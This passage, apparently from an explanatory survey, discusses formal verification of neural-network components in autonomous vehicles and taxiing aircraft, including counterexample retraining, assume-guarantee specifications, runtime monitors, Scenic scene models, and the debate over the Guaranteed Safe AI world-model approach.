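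The link between scenes and images is also crude. The researchers set it by hand, and in every case they report in detail, the distance in metres is 200 times the depth coordinate in the cube, so a depth of 0.2 stands for 40 metres. This choice determines whether a car drawn at depth 0.2 looks as it would to a real camera 40 metres away. AlexNet (2012) and Inception-v3 (2015) were both trained on a general collection of photographs rather than on road scenes.

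The study also could not have shown that the car was safe. Dreossi and colleagues write that "one cannot expect to prove system correctness" for complicated simulations like these. They suggest the same division of labour could support a proof if engineers had a verifier for the two simplified systems and a systematic way to cover the region of uncertainty, but they left this for later work.

### Retraining on the counterexamples

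The group also tried to repair a network with its own counterexamples, using a second braking system in a driving simulator from the online education company Udacity. The car followed a fixed route and braked whenever a small network detected a cow on the road. The network had been trained on 800 images and was right on 95% of another 200.

Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's sideways position, the direction it faced and the amount of red in the picture. They found that the network misclassified a cluster of images and one isolated image. The car hit the cow in most of the simulations with such images. This was hard to predict from the network's 95% accuracy because the failures were concentrated in particular kinds of scene.

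In the 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a training loss that tolerates errors made with low confidence. For two labels it is

loss = max(0, k + confidence in the wrong label − confidence in the right label).

With k = −0.1, the network incurs no loss unless its confidence in the wrong label exceeds its confidence in the correct one by more than 0.1. The network trained this way correctly classified 89% of the counterexamples but only 50% of the original test images. Dreossi and colleagues considered the 89% figure promising but called the result very preliminary.

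Less encouragingly, the network had apparently learned almost nothing about cows. A network that gives both labels a confidence of 0.5 for every image has a loss of max(0, −0.1) = 0, so training would not improve it further. Its log-loss, another measure of error that the paper reports, would be about 0.69. The trained network's log-loss was close to that, at 0.70 on the original images and 0.68 on the counterexamples. If most of the counterexamples contained a cow, a slight lean towards "cow" would be enough to explain how the network got 89% of them right.

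The second remedy was to add the misclassified images to the training set and retrain the network, once with a standard loss and once with the tolerant loss. Both new networks were about 92% accurate, but the car still hit the obstacle in the difficult scenes. It was moving more slowly than before when it did, because the networks detected the obstacle earlier and the car braked sooner. Dreossi and colleagues concluded that simply retraining on some counterexamples may not remove them all, though it could limit the damage.

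The specification doesn't capture this improvement because it requires the distance to stay above zero, which a collision at walking pace violates just as one at full speed does. A pedestrian could be bruised in the slower collision and killed in the faster one. To credit the retrained network, an engineer would have to add a requirement on impact speed, for example that the car must be below a certain speed whenever the distance reaches zero.

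## Can a system-level specification do without one for the network?

Engineers can search for crashes with only a specification of the whole car and a simulator. Proving that there are none usually requires reasoning about each component separately, so they also need a specification for the neural network, which the Berkeley researchers had hoped to avoid.

In their 2018 survey, Seshia and colleagues proposed semantic robustness as the link. It requires the network to treat images of similar scenes alike. Suppose two scenes are identical except that a car is 40 metres ahead in one and 41 metres ahead in the other. If the engineers count these scenes as similar, the network must give both images the same label. A car that is 45 pixels wide at 40 metres is about 44 pixels wide at 41. Most pixels hardly change, but a few at the car's edge switch from red paint to grey road. A local robustness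 property that allows each pixel to change by at most 1% therefore doesn't cover this pair, although a driver would see no real difference.

Seshia and colleagues left most parts of the property undefined. A scene description should include the positions of cars, and perhaps drizzle or dirt on the lens. The procedure that turns scenes into images is in practice a simulator, whose images may differ from a real camera's. Engineers also have to decide which scenes are similar, since a difference of one metre matters far more at a distance of 3 metres than at 40.

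Even with all of this settled, the property has no connection to braking. A detector that never reports a car satisfies it, and a vehicle relying on that detector would crash.

### Deriving the network's specification

Corina Păsăreanu of NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues found a more direct link in 2023. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, used assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves a system correct from separate promises about its parts. They split an autonomous vehicle into M₁, the controller and the vehicle's movement, and M₂, the camera and the neural network. For a requirement P on the whole vehicle and an assumption A about the network's outputs, the rule is:

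1. M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds.
2. M₂ satisfies A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

An algorithm calculates A from M₁ and P without examining the network. It considers every output the network could produce at each step, traces the consequences, and forbids the outputs that could lead to a violation. A is called the weakest assumption because it forbids nothing else.

This was tried on TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it. The simplest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight ahead and right).

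Consider an aircraft that is on the right and pointing right. In the model, going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would break the angle limit, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left if the network outputs "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" or "centre, pointing right". The algorithm therefore derives this condition:

if the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the output must be one of those three.

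This component-level specification comes entirely from the requirement on the aircraft. It's weaker than requiring the correct answer, because two of the three permitted outputs are wrong but harmless. It also refers to the aircraft's true position, which engineers know for a simulated or labelled image, so it doesn't have to define a centre line in pixels.

The size of the network does not affect the calculation. In the simplest model, M₁ has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 position bands instead of 3, M₁ has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the algorithm took about 82 seconds.

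Step 2, proving that the camera and network satisfy A, is missing. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible because it would require a mathematical model of the camera, the light and every skid mark on the taxiway. They suggested using A as a run-time monitor instead, a program that checks the network's outputs during operation and aborts if one violates A.

The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it needs a version of A stated only in terms of the network's outputs. This is possible here because the model aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the monitor can compute its position from the commands that the outputs produce. A real aircraft might slide on a wet taxiway, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

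The monitor can also abort very often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated that the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network. Aborting is tolerable on a taxiway, where the aircraft can stop, but an aircraft about to land would need another safe option.

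### When the network breaks its specification

Engineers can't tell from a derived specification how dangerous the aircraft is if the network sometimes violates it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the probability of an accident. It replaces TaxiNet with a table showing how often the network gave each output for each true position and heading. A standard tool can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to break one of the limits.

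They made separate tables for bright and dark images because the network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The results below cover two consecutive 20-step periods. The aircraft has a more than 90% probability of starting in the centre and pointing straight ahead, and the figures are for the worst start that this allows.

| Lighting | Probability of breaking a limit |
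|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images together | 0.307 |

The last figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. Pooling the images would have hidden this from an engineer.

Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for when nobody knows the order of bright and dark periods in advance. If a starting condition limits the risk in any one period to ε, and the aircraft meets this condition again after every period it survives, the risk over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They could prove this for TaxiNet with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after five periods, far too high to justify using the system.

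Watson and colleagues caution against relying on the exact probabilities, because they come from a highly simplified model. The model draws the network's error afresh at each step, but a skid mark that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next, so the aircraft may have less chance to recover than it does in the model.

### Describing the environment

TaxiNet's risk depends on the light, and the analysis accounts for this only because someone thought to separate bright images from dark ones. Any conclusion about a whole system depends in the same way on E, the model of its environment. The Berkeley group's main tool for writing such models is Scenic, a programming language for describing distributions of scenes. A Scenic program can give a range of positions for a car and how likely each one is, rather than a single position. Engineers can then sample as many scenes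 from the program as they want.

*Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023), which VeHICaL helped to fund, gives an example with two cars. The first drives to a junction and turns left, turns right or goes straight on with equal probability. The second must follow 5 to 15 metres behind. The program varies the cars' starting positions and directions, as well as the position and colour of an obstacle placed after the junction to mislead their vision systems.

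Engineers can use the program for falsification or to estimate how often violations occur. If 1,000 independent runs contain no violation, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. This rate applies only to scenes drawn from the program, so if the program generates dangerous situations less often than they really occur, the estimate will be too low. The simulator's images must also resemble those of a real camera closely enough to cause the same errors.

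These simulations are slow, so Yalcinkaya and colleagues split the journey at the junction. They simulated the approach until the distribution of the cars' final positions settled, then started all three routes beyond the junction from that distribution. *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia, 2024), a later summary, reports that this took about half as many simulation steps as simulating whole journeys to find a counterexample, and about a quarter as many to estimate the probability. The estimate differed by about 2% from the whole-journey estimate.

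The method works only for requirements that one can check at each moment without knowing the past, such as a requirement on the distance between the cars. It does not work for a rule that the car must brake within half a second of detecting an obstacle, because the half second might begin before the junction and end after it.

### Monitoring the assumptions

No environment model can list everything that might happen on a road. In their 2017 paper, Seshia and colleagues therefore proposed that the car check the model's assumptions while it drives. Engineers would first find assumptions about the environment under which the car would meet its requirement. The car would then use its sensors to monitor them, for example by tracking nearby vehicles, their speeds and the apparent intentions of their drivers.

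Suppose a proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If the monitor measures 9 m/s², the proof no longer applies, and the car could warn its driver or switch to a more cautious controller. Seshia and colleagues therefore wanted a human operator to be able to understand the assumptions, which fits VeHICaL's interest in shared control. They also wanted the assumptions to be as weak as possible, but recognised that an assumption that is easy to monitor and explain may have to be stricter than necessary. By 2017 they had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

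Engineers who use a monitor must still prove that it detects every violation and that the car can reach safety after the alarm. If the assumption is that the camera can see every pedestrian, the camera can't check it, so the car would need another sensor with different weaknesses. A monitor can also detect hard braking accurately but too late to avoid a collision. The engineers therefore need to prove that the fallback works from every situation in which the monitor might trigger it.

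### When the whole system has no exact requirement

Specifying the whole system first doesn't help with a network that decides on loan applications, because the network is the whole system. A specification can still set rules about applications and decisions. But the bank also cares about what happens afterwards, such as whether borrowers can repay, which isn't part of the network's inputs or outputs.

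One response is to add a model of what happens next. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this for AI in general, including systems more capable than people. Seshia is one of the seventeen authors. They keep the basic structure of formal verification, with three parts besides the AI system itself:

- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
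- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. For the loan network, a world model could predict how each decision affects an applicant's finances. An engineer could then require that at most 2% of approved borrowers default. That requirement is precise, but the guarantee is only as good as the model's predictions of who will default.

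Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics higher still. They also rank specifications, from the intuitions of human judges up to a complete description of everything people might want in every situation. The braking requirement is in the middle, among hand-written rules for limited properties.

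A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify than a car. The harm from recommending a medicine can depend on what else the person is taking and whether they follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a good specification would need a very detailed world model. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read the beliefs of an opaque network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could use another neural network to recognise harm, but this has the same weakness as using one to recognise stop signs.

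### Can a world model support a guarantee?

The strongest objection is that a proof applies to the model rather than the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal errors, but this could not guarantee a safe landing or even rule out a faulty transistor. Dickson makes the same point about self-driving cars, which have no proof that they won't crash despite very large investments in their safety. The threats that most worry AI safety researchers are even harder to model because they involve human bodies and minds. For comparison, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

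Dickson describes supporters of the approach as seeking failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications with probabilities of harm, as Martinez Suñe pointed out in a reply. Dickson's main objection still applies, because a calculated probability of 1% is also a statement about the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also want the guarantee to account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Establishing ε requires observing the real world, so the approach still depends on the kind of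 testing that Dalrymple and colleagues consider insufficient on its own.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives a fuller reply. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a world model can be inexact as long as it is true. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if the danger starts at 60. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can happen and possibly more. Ammann would add a run-time monitor and a simple backup controller. The main controller could act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety, so the verifier would need to check only a few steps ahead.

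This is a good answer for systems like an aircraft on a taxiway. But Seshia and colleagues warned in 2017 that over-approximate models of traffic would produce too many false alarms. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car, so no controller can pass verification. If the model excludes swerving, it may be false. Engineers need a model that is accurate but still restrictive enough to prove something useful, and Ammann does not show that one exists for human behaviour. Ammann's example of a useful simplified model, the simulation used to train a table-tennis robot, has no certified limit on its error.

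Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software developer, had already argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem. Responding to Ammann in a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware", asked for a demonstration, and argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That last argument seems wrong, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful when something checks them. The request for a demonstration is reasonable, though, since Ammann's case for modelling more complex systems relies partly on future AI tools to build the models.

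Later work has not settled the dispute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models with errors that engineers can measure, and cites early results for parts of this plan.

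*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a theoretical limit on what any sound verification system can prove, however much computing power it has. This limit matters less to engineers because they need to certify only the system they are building, not every safe system, and they can design theirs to make the proof easier.

A more practical problem is how to judge whether a learned world model is safe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone are not enough. For example, a traffic model could predict almost every driver correctly and still fail to predict a driver who swerves.
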